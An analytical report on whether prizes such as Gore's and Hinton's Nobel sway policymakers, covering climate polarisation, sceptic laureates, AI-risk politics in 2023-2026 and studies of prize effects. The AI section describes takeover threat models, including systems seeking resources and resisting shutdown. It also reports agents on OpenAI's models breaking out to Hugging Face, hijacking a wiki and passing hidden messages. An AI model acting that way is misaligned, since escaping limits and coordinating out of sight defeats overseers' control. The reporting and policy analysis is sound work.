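Critics have often accused Gore of making climate change more partisan. In the Breakthrough Institute's *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014), Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus noted that the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried a great deal or a fair amount about the issue grew from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. They quoted Anthony Leiserowitz, a Yale researcher who had studied the film's audience. He said that for every person the film engaged, at least one other was put off by a long-standing dislike of Gore.

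Gallup ran polls in March 2007, before the prize, and in March 2008, after it. The table gives the gap between the parties in percentage points, calculated from figures that Dunlap and colleagues published.

| Belief | 2001 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 12 | 25 | 24 | 34 | 41 |
| Humans are the main cause | 17 | 25 | 29 | 32 | 37 |
| News exaggerates the problem | 21 | 38 | 42 | 42 | 47 |
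| Worry a great deal | 22 | 32 | 34 | 29 | 34 |

In the top row, the gap between the parties grew by ten points in a year, but this is weak evidence that the prize split the country. The gap grew by three points on human causes, stayed the same on news coverage and shrank by five on worry. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults, perhaps a third of them from each party, so chance alone could move a gap by about ten points from one year to the next.

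Averaged over the four questions, the gap between the parties grew by 2.4 points a year from 2001 to 2006, before the film reached cinemas. It grew by 2.3 points in the year of the film, by 2.0 in the year of the prize, and by 2.8 a year from 2008 to 2010. If the prize had driven the parties apart, one would expect the gap to grow much faster afterwards, and it did not. The result also depends on the measure. On the worry question, the gap widened by 11 points between 2006 and 2008 among those who worried at least a fair amount, but narrowed by three among those who worried a great deal.

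The prize does not seem to have persuaded more Americans that scientists agreed about warming, even though the IPCC was a joint winner. In Gallup polls in both 2006 and 2008, 65% of Americans believed that most scientists thought warming was occurring. The share went from 55% to 54% among Republicans and stayed at 75% among Democrats.

Robert Brulle's 2012 study cannot rule out that Al Gore caused the split between the parties over climate change. Its index measured the concern of the whole public, which can rise while the parties move apart. Scientific American reported that the study tracked how often *The New York Times* mentioned Gore's film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. According to The Conversation's *Ten years on*, Brulle said the findings "should close down forever the idea" that Gore had caused the split.

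A better case against Gore rests on who appeared in the news. In The Conversation's *An inconvenient truth about An Inconvenient Truth*, Merkley and Stecula reported that he featured in 48% of Fox News's climate stories in 2006 and 57% in 2007. Senator James Inhofe, the leading Republican opponent of climate science, featured in none in 2006 and 1% in 2007. Republican politicians sent few messages about climate change, and these took no clear side until Barack Obama's presidency. Conservative viewers therefore heard a clear position mainly from a Democrat they were likely to dislike.

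Gore could plausibly have hardened opinion this way, but mostly before he won the prize. He already appeared in nearly half of Fox's climate stories the year before. His campaign may well have contributed to a trend that was under way by 2003, and the prize probably added little. Gallup found that Republican worry rose between 2004 and 2007. It linked an earlier fall, in 2001, to the scepticism of the Republican president, George W. Bush.

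The changes in belief after the 2008 election fit an explanation based on party better than one based on the prize. A year after the award, both presidential candidates accepted that human activity was warming the planet. Science News' *(Political) party animals* reported that Dunlap and McCright thought a victory for the Republican, John McCain, might offer the best chance of winning over sceptics, and that Republicans might resist if Obama won and proposed costly policies. Obama won, and by March 2010 the share of Republicans who believed that warming had begun had fallen from 42% to 29%, while the share who believed that most scientists agreed had fallen from 54% to 38%. The recession may also have played a part, because Democrats' belief that warming had begun dropped too, from 76% to 70%. In 2009 a bill to cap emissions passed the House with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never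 voted on it.

### Honours against the consensus

Frederick Seitz was a solid-state physicist who was president of the National Academy of Sciences in the 1960s and won the National Medal of Science. He later ran a research funding programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds. In 1984 he founded the Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg.

In 1989 the institute published a report arguing that the sun might explain much of the warming, and Nierenberg briefed White House staff on it. He had relevant standing, having directed a leading oceanographic institution and chaired an Academy study of carbon dioxide. But President George H. W. Bush's chief of staff already opposed limits on emissions, so the report may have given him a justification for his position more than it shaped his beliefs.

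Seitz used his honours more directly. In *The Wall Street Journal* in June 1996, he accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review by altering a chapter on human influence after scientists had approved it. Seitz, who had not taken part in the report, cited his presidency of the Academy to show how unusual he thought this was. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, and about forty colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required.

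Two years later Seitz signed a letter that went out with the Oregon Petition, a statement that there was no convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. He identified himself in the letter as a past president of the Academy. The mailing included an article in the typeface and layout of the Academy's journal, which had never published it. In an unusual statement, the Academy's council said that the Academy had nothing to do with the petition. Senator Chuck Hagel, a sponsor of the 1997 resolution, still cited the signatures to support his opposition to a treaty.

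The petition's organisers eventually collected more than 31,000 names, including 39 climatologists by the organisers' count. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign. Well over ten million Americans have one, so the signatories were at most about 0.3% of those eligible, which is very weak evidence for the petition's claim.

Ivar Giaever shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on superconductors. In 2011 he resigned from the American Physical Society because it had called the evidence for warming "incontrovertible". He had joined other laureates in endorsing Obama in 2008, so party loyalty doesn't explain his view. He told a meeting of laureates in 2012 that he had prepared by spending perhaps half a day on Google. He spoke against the consensus again at the 2015 meeting, two days before other laureates there signed the Mainau Declaration.

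John Clauser shared the 2022 physics prize for experiments on quantum entanglement. Within a year he had told an audience in Seoul "I don't believe there is a climate crisis", and had joined the board of the CO2 Coalition, which people from the Marshall Institute had set up in 2015 as the institute closed. He argued that clouds act as a thermostat and that climate models neglect this. The International Monetary Fund invited him to give a talk on climate models and then postponed it, which brought him further coverage. Few organisations would have asked a retired quantum physicist about clouds before October 2022, so the prize plainly brought him attention, although it gave no new information about clouds.

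### When two eminent scientists disagree

A television producer who wants a debate can find a laureate for each side. If a viewer thinks both are equally good at judging whether a danger is real, hearing them will not change her belief. For example, if one laureate's warning multiplies her odds that the danger is real by three, the other's dismissal divides them by three.

Dunlap and colleagues describe how opponents of regulation used a few dissenting scientists in this way, helped by journalists' habit of presenting both sides. About one American in five still thinks scientists disagree a lot about whether the world is warming, according to the National Center for Science Education's summary of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). Researchers have tested in many experiments whether telling people how many scientists agree corrects this belief.

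Counting the laureates on each side is less informative than it seems, because the 76 who signed the Mainau Declaration were relying on the IPCC. It is more useful to compare the IPCC's assessment with the half day Ivar Giaever spent researching the subject on Google.

Policymakers can also check what work a prize rewarded. Clauser won his for work on entangled photons, while Manabe won his for the climate models that Clauser disputes. By 2021, policymakers could also compare the models' old predictions with thermometer and satellite records, the one check that is impossible when a risk is wholly speculative. The upper atmosphere had cooled while the surface warmed, as Manabe's model had predicted in 1967.

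Few people make such checks, and many seem to use their party as a guide to which expert to believe. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians than among citizens* (Brack, Kotz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups in eight countries and found that politicians were more divided along ideological lines. Right-wing representatives doubted human-caused warming more than right-wing voters did. Parties may choose sceptics as candidates, or politicians may adopt the doubts that suit their policies. In either case, the divide among politicians persisted even though legislators have staff and can summon eminent scientists as witnesses.

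## Warnings about artificial intelligence, 2018 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began warning that AI might escape human control and wipe out humanity, an idea LeCun dismissed. Hinton then shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, so he has given governments much the same warning before and after winning it. If the prize strongly affects policymakers, comparing their responses to him before and after should show the effect.

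### How people might lose control

Engineers train a neural network rather than write out its behaviour line by line. The training procedure adjusts billions of connection strengths until the network gives better answers, and nobody can yet read those numbers well enough to predict everything the finished system will try to do. People who warn about AI fear that a very capable system will end up with a goal its makers did not intend. Money, computing power and protection against being switched off would help with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to seek them. If it also planned and persuaded better than people do, they might be unable to stop it. Many of those who give this warning expect AI to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, which would leave less time to correct mistakes.

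All of this was speculative in 2023, and supporters relied on argument, analogies with evolution and tests of much weaker systems. LeCun argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and need not accompany intelligence, that language models understand too little of the physical world, and that engineers can build limits into the systems that replace them. Days after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, The Wall Street Journal quoted LeCun as calling talk of AI's threat to humanity "complete B.S."

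### Two awards for neural networks

Hinton's Turing Award recognised methods that made neural networks useful. His Nobel Prize recognised an earlier invention, the Boltzmann machine, a network he built with ideas from physics. Neither committee assessed whether future AI systems would obey people. A policymaker who already knew about the Turing Award therefore learned almost nothing from the Nobel about how well Hinton judges the danger.

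Hinton still expected the Nobel Prize to help when he talked about AI risks. In the University of Toronto's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm* (2024), he predicted that it would "make people take me more seriously." He also said that Roger Grosse, a Toronto colleague with neither a Nobel Prize nor a Turing Award, had convinced him to go public with his concerns. As with Robert Pollack's telephone call to Paul Berg in 1971, a less eminent scientist persuaded a more eminent one, whose warning then reached far more people.

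Hinton usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. In 2024 he said that his own estimate was above 50% and that he lowered it to allow for colleagues who thought the risk was smaller. A policymaker who lowers his public figure again to allow for those colleagues counts their opinions twice.

A policymaker cannot settle the question by counting Turing Award winners. If Hinton, Bengio and LeCun reached their views independently and deserve equal weight, LeCun's disagreement cancels one of the other two men's warnings and leaves one. If Hinton and Bengio's opinions amount to only one independent judgement, LeCun's cancels it, and her belief in the risk should not change. Hinton's and Bengio's views are probably partly independent. In March 2023, before Hinton spoke out, Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he was not simply following Hinton.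 But the same new language models had alarmed them both.

The table sets the honours beside the main warnings and government responses.

| Date | Honours | Warnings and evidence | Government responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Hinton, Bengio and LeCun receive the 2018 Turing Award | | |
| May 2023 | | Hinton leaves Google; extinction statement | British summit and US executive order follow that autumn |
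| October 2024 | Hinton wins the Nobel Prize in Physics | | |
| January 2025 | | | Trump revokes the executive order |
| September 2025 | | | California enacts a safety law |
| October 2025 | | Statement against superintelligence | |
| July 2026 | | Appeals by laureates; news of a break-out by OpenAI's agents | |
| September 2026 | | Anthropic researcher resigns; more break-outs come to light | Senate briefing and several bills |
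| October 2026 | | | Trump announces an AI task force |

### Governments respond before the Nobel Prize

Hinton left his job at Google in early May 2023 so that he could speak freely. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but LeCun did not.

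Within days the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and a week later he announced an international summit. Bengio testified to a Senate subcommittee in July. In October President Joe Biden ordered companies developing the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. At the summit in November, 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

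But governments had begun paying attention before the statement appeared. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies six days earlier, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to the Senate on 16 May. A major reason for both events was ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released the previous November. Biden's deputy chief of staff also told the Associated Press that the president had become more concerned about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue.

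The best measure of officials' views in this period comes from two surveys of local US officials. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, narrowing the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16.

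The change is far too large to be chance, and Hinton's Nobel Prize cannot have caused it, because he won the prize more than a year later. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the wider surge in regulation, but say that they themselves cannot rule out other influences. Hinton's departure from Google may be one, since the second survey began the month he left. He had held the Turing Award for four years by then, so an honour could still have played a part, though few county commissioners would have heard of the award.

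Officials' support for regulation is also weak evidence that they feared extinction. They worried about far more familiar harms, with 83% expecting more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. They did become more pessimistic about AI in general. In 2022, 37% expected its overall effect by 2100 to be positive and 35% negative, and a year later the figures were 22% and 55%. Republicans and Democrats held similar views on most of the risks but differed more over what governments should do. Only 30% of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

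### After the Nobel Prize

In the months after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, governments in Washington and London gave his warning less weight. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and Britain soon replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute. The prize did not cause these changes. Trump had promised to repeal the order before Hinton won, and the change of president outweighed any effect the prize had.

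California's decisions before and after Hinton's prize are easier to compare. On 29 September 2024, nine days before the prize, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Hinton and Bengio had supported the bill, and LeCun had opposed it. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a different bill, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

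Newsom's decision to sign the second bill does not show that the Nobel Prize influenced him. The bill demanded much less than the one he vetoed in 2024, and it drew on a report by experts whose advice he had sought at the time of that veto. Anthropic also endorsed it. He could have made both decisions without changing his view of the chance of a catastrophe.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public supported building it. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also signed. Congress did not pass a ban, and few of its members were discussing the subject in public. An informal analysis from about this time used one language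 model to collect every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. It identified only about 20 members who had publicly taken seriously the prospect of AI as capable as people, and found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members.

Most of the members most worried about extinction were Democrats, but otherwise the scores followed no clear party pattern. The scores are noisy, and what politicians say in public may not match what they believe. Three of the most safety-minded members had technical training, among them Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s. Foster explained his worry without citing a laureate, by comparing AI with living things, many of which have evolved to deceive. Don Beyer of Virginia, who was studying machine learning at 75, argued that even a one in 1,000 chance of disaster was worth taking seriously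 while thoughtful people like Hinton were worried.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, made the clearest use of the prize itself. On 24 March 2026, according to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate that Hinton had received a Nobel Prize in Physics and put the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20%. Sanders used the prize as an *expert cue*, a sign of expert opinion that people rely on instead of checking the argument. But he named many more company chiefs and investors than laureates, and he closed by calling for a moratorium on new data centres, which he justified mainly by jobs, electricity bills and the power of billionaires. He said Congress had done "Not much" about AI and blamed campaign contributions, so by his account disbelief was not legislators' main problem.

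Other members gave a different reason for alarm. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House roundtable on 16 April at which many members worried about Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company limited access to it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". A panellist who heads a technology think tank replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but wanted the government to fund safety research.

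National security specialists were also worried by then. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 of them, most of whom worked or had worked for the US government. About 87% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Of those who stated both the risk of catastrophe they expected and the risk they would accept, 61% put the expected risk at or above the acceptable one. However, respondents ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the top threat to national security.

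More than 93% of these specialists had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are not typical officials. The Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. Nobody had asked the same questions before October 2024, so the results cannot show whether the Nobel Prize changed any minds. According to the survey, the specialists believed in the danger but had not got institutions to act on it. In the foreword, a retired general and the head of the institute that ran the survey called this gap between judgement and action "the finding underneath all other findings".

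### Break-outs and a resignation

The evidence changed in the summer of 2026 with news about AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, agents running on OpenAI's models coordinated a break-out to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and then hijacked a German wiki for two months. News of the incident emerged in July, the same month that Nobel laureates issued new appeals about AI. In early September, six research groups said that the agents had used at least ten other sites to pass messages.

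Officials now had direct evidence for some steps of the argument, since AI systems had worked together to exceed their limits. Like the wildfires that lifted smoke high into the atmosphere, these incidents tested part of a theory, but the catastrophe itself remained unobserved. Careless security could also explain the incidents, and it would allow break-outs whether or not AI will one day overpower people. They are therefore stronger evidence that companies cannot reliably contain today's agents than that humanity will lose control of later ones.

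In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Reuters' *AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings by the two companies' staff and included lawmakers who rarely join debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules. A smaller number of Republicans joined them, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, who wanted a special session on AI.

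Coxon had no major scientific honour. He had inside knowledge, and he was giving up a career, which made his warning more convincing, just as halting their own experiments had made the biologists of 1974 more convincing. But earlier employees who spoke out also had inside knowledge, and some had resigned. The break-outs better explain why Coxon's warning was received differently, because his accusation could refer to actual events. Reuters also names them as a reason for the calls for regulation. Chance may have contributed too, since his posts spread unusually fast on X.

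Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote in a letter that the break-outs had removed doubts about the danger. Policymakers rarely state what they counted as evidence, but these two were hardly doubters, having led the Senate hearings at which Altman and Bengio testified in 2023. Legislators who want a bill also find it easier to point to a break-in than to a professor's estimate. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported separate demands to OpenAI for information about Hugging Face.

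OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Governments find it easier to regulate an industry that has stopped fighting regulation, as they did with the makers of CFCs. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee on a bipartisan bill. Cruz, who chairs the committee, was drafting one with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", so neither Coxon nor that summer's worst news had prompted it.

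### Hinton's briefing to the Senate

On 9 September Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, broke the news that Sanders would hold a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. Sanders invited three speakers: Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He invited nobody from the AI companies, whose chief executives had dominated the Senate's best-known meeting on AI in 2023.

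Sanders said he wanted to discuss the recent incident and the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, so the break-out seems to have prompted the briefing. Hinton's standing helps to explain why he was included. Sanders had been quoting him for months, so the briefing is not evidence that Hinton had persuaded a new senator. The day before the briefing, Sanders and Bannon had both called for slowing AI down (Barrett, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*).

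On his way out, Hinton warned that there was "perhaps a year" left to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a HuffPost Greece report. Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and he called for a regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Tegmark saw the senators' reactions firsthand, but he was also campaigning for the change he described.

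That evening Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring developers of advanced AI to install a "kill switch" under their own control. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared a vague rule would cover search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay.

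Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, had reported Kennedy's plan before dawn, so Hinton could not have persuaded him that day, though the dates alone might suggest he did. Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill before the November elections "would be impossible", and afterwards he saw "no appetite in my caucus" for one, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

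The bill was not Hinton's remedy either. *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told CNN a kill switch would not hold up in the long run. He has often argued that a system cleverer than people could talk them out of using one. Hinton and Kennedy could agree about the danger but disagree about what to do, as Sagan and Reagan did on nuclear winter.

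A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much stricter bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likens to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

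### Trump and Congress after September

On 14 September, two days before the briefing, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He softened within weeks. On 4 October he announced a task force on the subject, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

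Trump did not say that a scientist had persuaded him. He knew of the same break-outs and public alarm as everyone else, and he was preparing to meet China's president. His words also changed more than his policy, so he may have decided the risk was worth mentioning without thinking it much more likely.

On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether they could introduce one before the elections. The talks stalled less than two weeks after a Nobel laureate told senators that they had perhaps a year. Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, described senior Democrats demanding restrictions again in late November, this time in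 response to reports of safety alarms inside the AI companies. Congress does not appear to have passed any such law by early December.

### Why these events cannot isolate the prize

Hinton's Nobel Prize in October 2024 came closest to a natural test, because his standing changed while his warning stayed the same. But the United States elected a new president four weeks later. By the time officials reacted strongly, the prize was almost two years old, and within a few weeks they had to deal with the break-outs, Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's request for rules and an approaching election, any of which could have drawn their attention.

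Senators heard from both Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Cotra, who had direct knowledge of the breach, in the same one-hour briefing, so a senator who left more worried might have been responding to Hinton's prize or to Cotra's knowledge of the breach. Experiments on messages about AI risk can at least hold the news constant while varying what people read.

Comparing Hinton with Bengio gives a rough test, outside the laboratory, of the Nobel Prize's effect. Bengio shared the Turing Award with Hinton and gives a similar warning, but he has no Nobel Prize. Governments were consulting him well before Hinton won his in October 2024, and after the 2023 summit he led an international scientific report on AI safety for them. A researcher could count how often legislators invited or quoted each man before and after Hinton's prize. If Hinton's count rose much faster, the prize probably brought him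 attention. The comparison would be imperfect, since Hinton is retired, speaks more bluntly and offers a memorable number. It would also not show whether the legislators who quoted him believed him.

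## What a prize does to attention and judgement

We cannot isolate the effect of Hinton's Nobel Prize from the events around it. An experiment avoids this problem by changing only the name on a document. Researchers have done this with a laureate's name, though they tested academic reviewers, not officials.

### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, a junior researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor on the team sent the paper out for review in versions that named Smith, Inoua or nobody as the author.

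The table gives the verdicts of 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not influence who agreed to take part.

| Author named on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| Nobody | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The name also changed how reviewers judged the evidence. Almost three in five of those who saw Smith's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with about a third of those who saw no name and a fifth of those who saw Inoua's. Smith's name had about the same effect on reviewers with many citations as on those with few.

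Other researchers received invitations that named an author. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Compared with naming nobody, naming Smith raised the share who agreed to review the paper by about eight percentage points and cut the share who recommended rejecting it by about 26, so in this case the name affected judgement more than attention.

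Huber and colleagues think the most likely explanation is the *halo effect*, the tendency to assume that someone who is good in one respect is good in others. Reviewers could not win Smith's favour, because he would not learn who they were.

Trusting a name can be reasonable, since successful economists probably write better papers on average. The experiment had no independent measure of the paper's quality, so the reviewers who saw no name may have been too harsh. But all the reviewers had the full manuscript, so they needed the author's reputation far less than a legislator reading a short briefing about a danger she cannot assess. Reviewers' verdicts also matter to her directly if she asks scientists which of their colleagues to believe.

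The experiment measured the effect of Smith's eminence as a whole, including his Nobel Prize, his citations and his reputation in the paper's subject. It could not isolate the effect of the prize because no reviewers saw the name of an equally famous economist without one. It also covered only one paper in one field.

Weaker signals of status seem to matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the author's country and university. They found only weak evidence that either affected the ratings (*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 2021). However, *The present and future of peer review* describes a computing conference at which reviewers who could see names and affiliations were significantly more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and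 companies.

### What happens to a prizewinner's field

A prize may also draw other scientists to the winner's subject. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, linked 405 prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. The measures of growth included papers, citations and the number of scientists entering the topic.

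The prizewinning topics began to pull ahead of the matched topics the year after the prize. Ten years later they had 40% more papers a year, 33% more citations and 37% more newcomers, almost half of whom were publishing for the first time.

Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused this growth. Prize committees may be good at choosing topics that are about to grow, and matching topics on their past growth cannot rule that out. Research grants do not seem to explain the growth, because among 2,853 of the topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health, that funding stayed level after the prize.

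If prizes cause some of the growth, they could affect policy slowly, by increasing research on a danger. More research need not make a danger look worse, and it made recombinant DNA look less dangerous. The growth also occurred in subjects the winner had already worked on, so Hinton's Nobel Prize might draw scientists to neural networks but not to the question of whether AI will obey people.

Some of the extra attention may be diverted from other scientists. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that after strong contenders missed a prize, their papers received fewer citations than expected. A policymaker looking for a second opinion may therefore be less likely to notice the people best able to give one.

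### Laureates' later papers

In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) traced the careers of 545 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine and found that the average citation impact of their papers fell briefly after the prize. If scientists simply followed status, it should have risen. Impact was 11.1% lower in the year after the prize than in the year before it, and it recovered by the fourth year. The drop was 18.1% for physicists, 13.4% for laureates in medicine and 4.8% for chemists. Laureates published about as many papers as before.

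Li and colleagues found that laureates' papers collected fewer citations after the prize. This suggests that a Nobel Prize does not make other scientists follow its holder into a new subject, and many laureates are working in a new subject when they warn about a danger. The paper's own conclusion, that scientists' attention follows the quality of work and not the status of its author, is stronger than the evidence supports. Laureates often changed subject after the prize, and their new topics tended to be less popular. A paper on an unpopular topic usually collects fewer citations however good it is, and without the prize the drop might have been larger.

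Citations to laureates' work as a whole also show little sign of a surge. Gingras and Wallace (2008), in *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners*, ranked physicists and chemists by citations and compared laureates with nominees, whose names the Nobel committees keep secret. Between 1901 and 1945, laureates' average rank peaked at about the time of the prize, then declined more slowly than it had climbed, a pattern that the nominees did not show.

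Specialists often recognise a future laureate long before the prize. *How citation boosts promote scientific paradigm shifts and Nobel Prizes* (Mazloumian, Eom and colleagues, 2011) reports that, among 124 laureates, a landmark paper led other scientists to cite its author's earlier work more, including some papers on unrelated subjects. This helps to reconcile the citation studies with the experiment on reviewers, because Smith's name carried decades of reputation, much of which he would have had without a Nobel Prize.

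### Laureates in the news

People outside science are less likely to have heard of a scientist before the prize. *The winner takes it all?* (Bucchi, 2018) describes the Nobel announcements as one of the occasions when science makes headlines around the world and reaches even people with little interest in it. *Visible Scientists, Media Coverage and National Identity* (Bucchi, 2012), an earlier study of Italian daily newspapers, found that science coverage depended on highly prominent individuals and, in the early twentieth century, often treated laureates as a source of national pride.

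*Geniuses, Heroes and Saints* (Bucchi, 2025) describes two popular images of the laureate, one as a national hero who competes peacefully for his country and the other as a kind of saint, modest and wholly devoted to science. The second image could matter to a policymaker, because a newspaper that portrays a discoverer as a saint vouches for his character as well as his work.

Politicians and other groups can make use of a famous scientist. *The Public Uses of Scientific Celebrity* (Bucchi, 2026) shows how various groups adopted Albert Einstein as a spokesman when he visited Italy, Japan and Sweden between 1921 and 1923. He was already a celebrity when he went to Italy, about a year before he received his Nobel Prize. Bucchi's studies explain how newspapers have presented laureates, but they do not measure how much coverage the same scientists would have received without the prize.

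Public curiosity about laureates fades quickly. Baram-Tsabari and Segev (2018) examined Google searches from 2012 to 2017 and found that the prizes led people to look up the discoveries as well as the laureates. But according to the Technion, Baram-Tsabari's university, their earlier research showed that searches for laureates' names halve each day after the announcement. At that rate, searches would fall below 1% of their initial level within a week.

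A prize can help a politician draw attention to a warning long after most people have stopped searching for the winner. Sanders, for example, cited Hinton's prize in the Senate 17 months after the announcement.

### The Peace Prize and its causes

The Norwegian committee that awards the Nobel Peace Prize often hopes to publicise a cause, whereas the science committees reward discoveries, so if any Nobel Prize brings lasting coverage to an issue, it should be the Peace Prize. In *Giving Peace a Chance?*, Tedford (2000) counted articles and letters about each winner's cause in *Time* and *Newsweek* in the years before and after the announcement.

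| Prize | Cause | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms | 281 | 127 |
| 1991 | Democracy in Burma | 2 | 4 |
| 1992 | Indigenous rights in Guatemala | 0 | 7 |
| 1993 | End of apartheid in South Africa | 35 | 54 |
| 1994 | Peace between Israelis and Palestinians | 34 | 28 |
| 1995 | Nuclear disarmament | 11 | 8 |
| 1996 | Self-determination in East Timor | 0 | 2 |
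| 1997 | Ban on land mines | 11 | 4 |

Tedford found no general increase in coverage after a prize. Gorbachev's coverage fell as he lost power, and South Africa's rose in the year of its first democratic election. Across the other six causes, the total number of items fell from 58 to 53. Four of the seven items on Guatemala were readers' letters.

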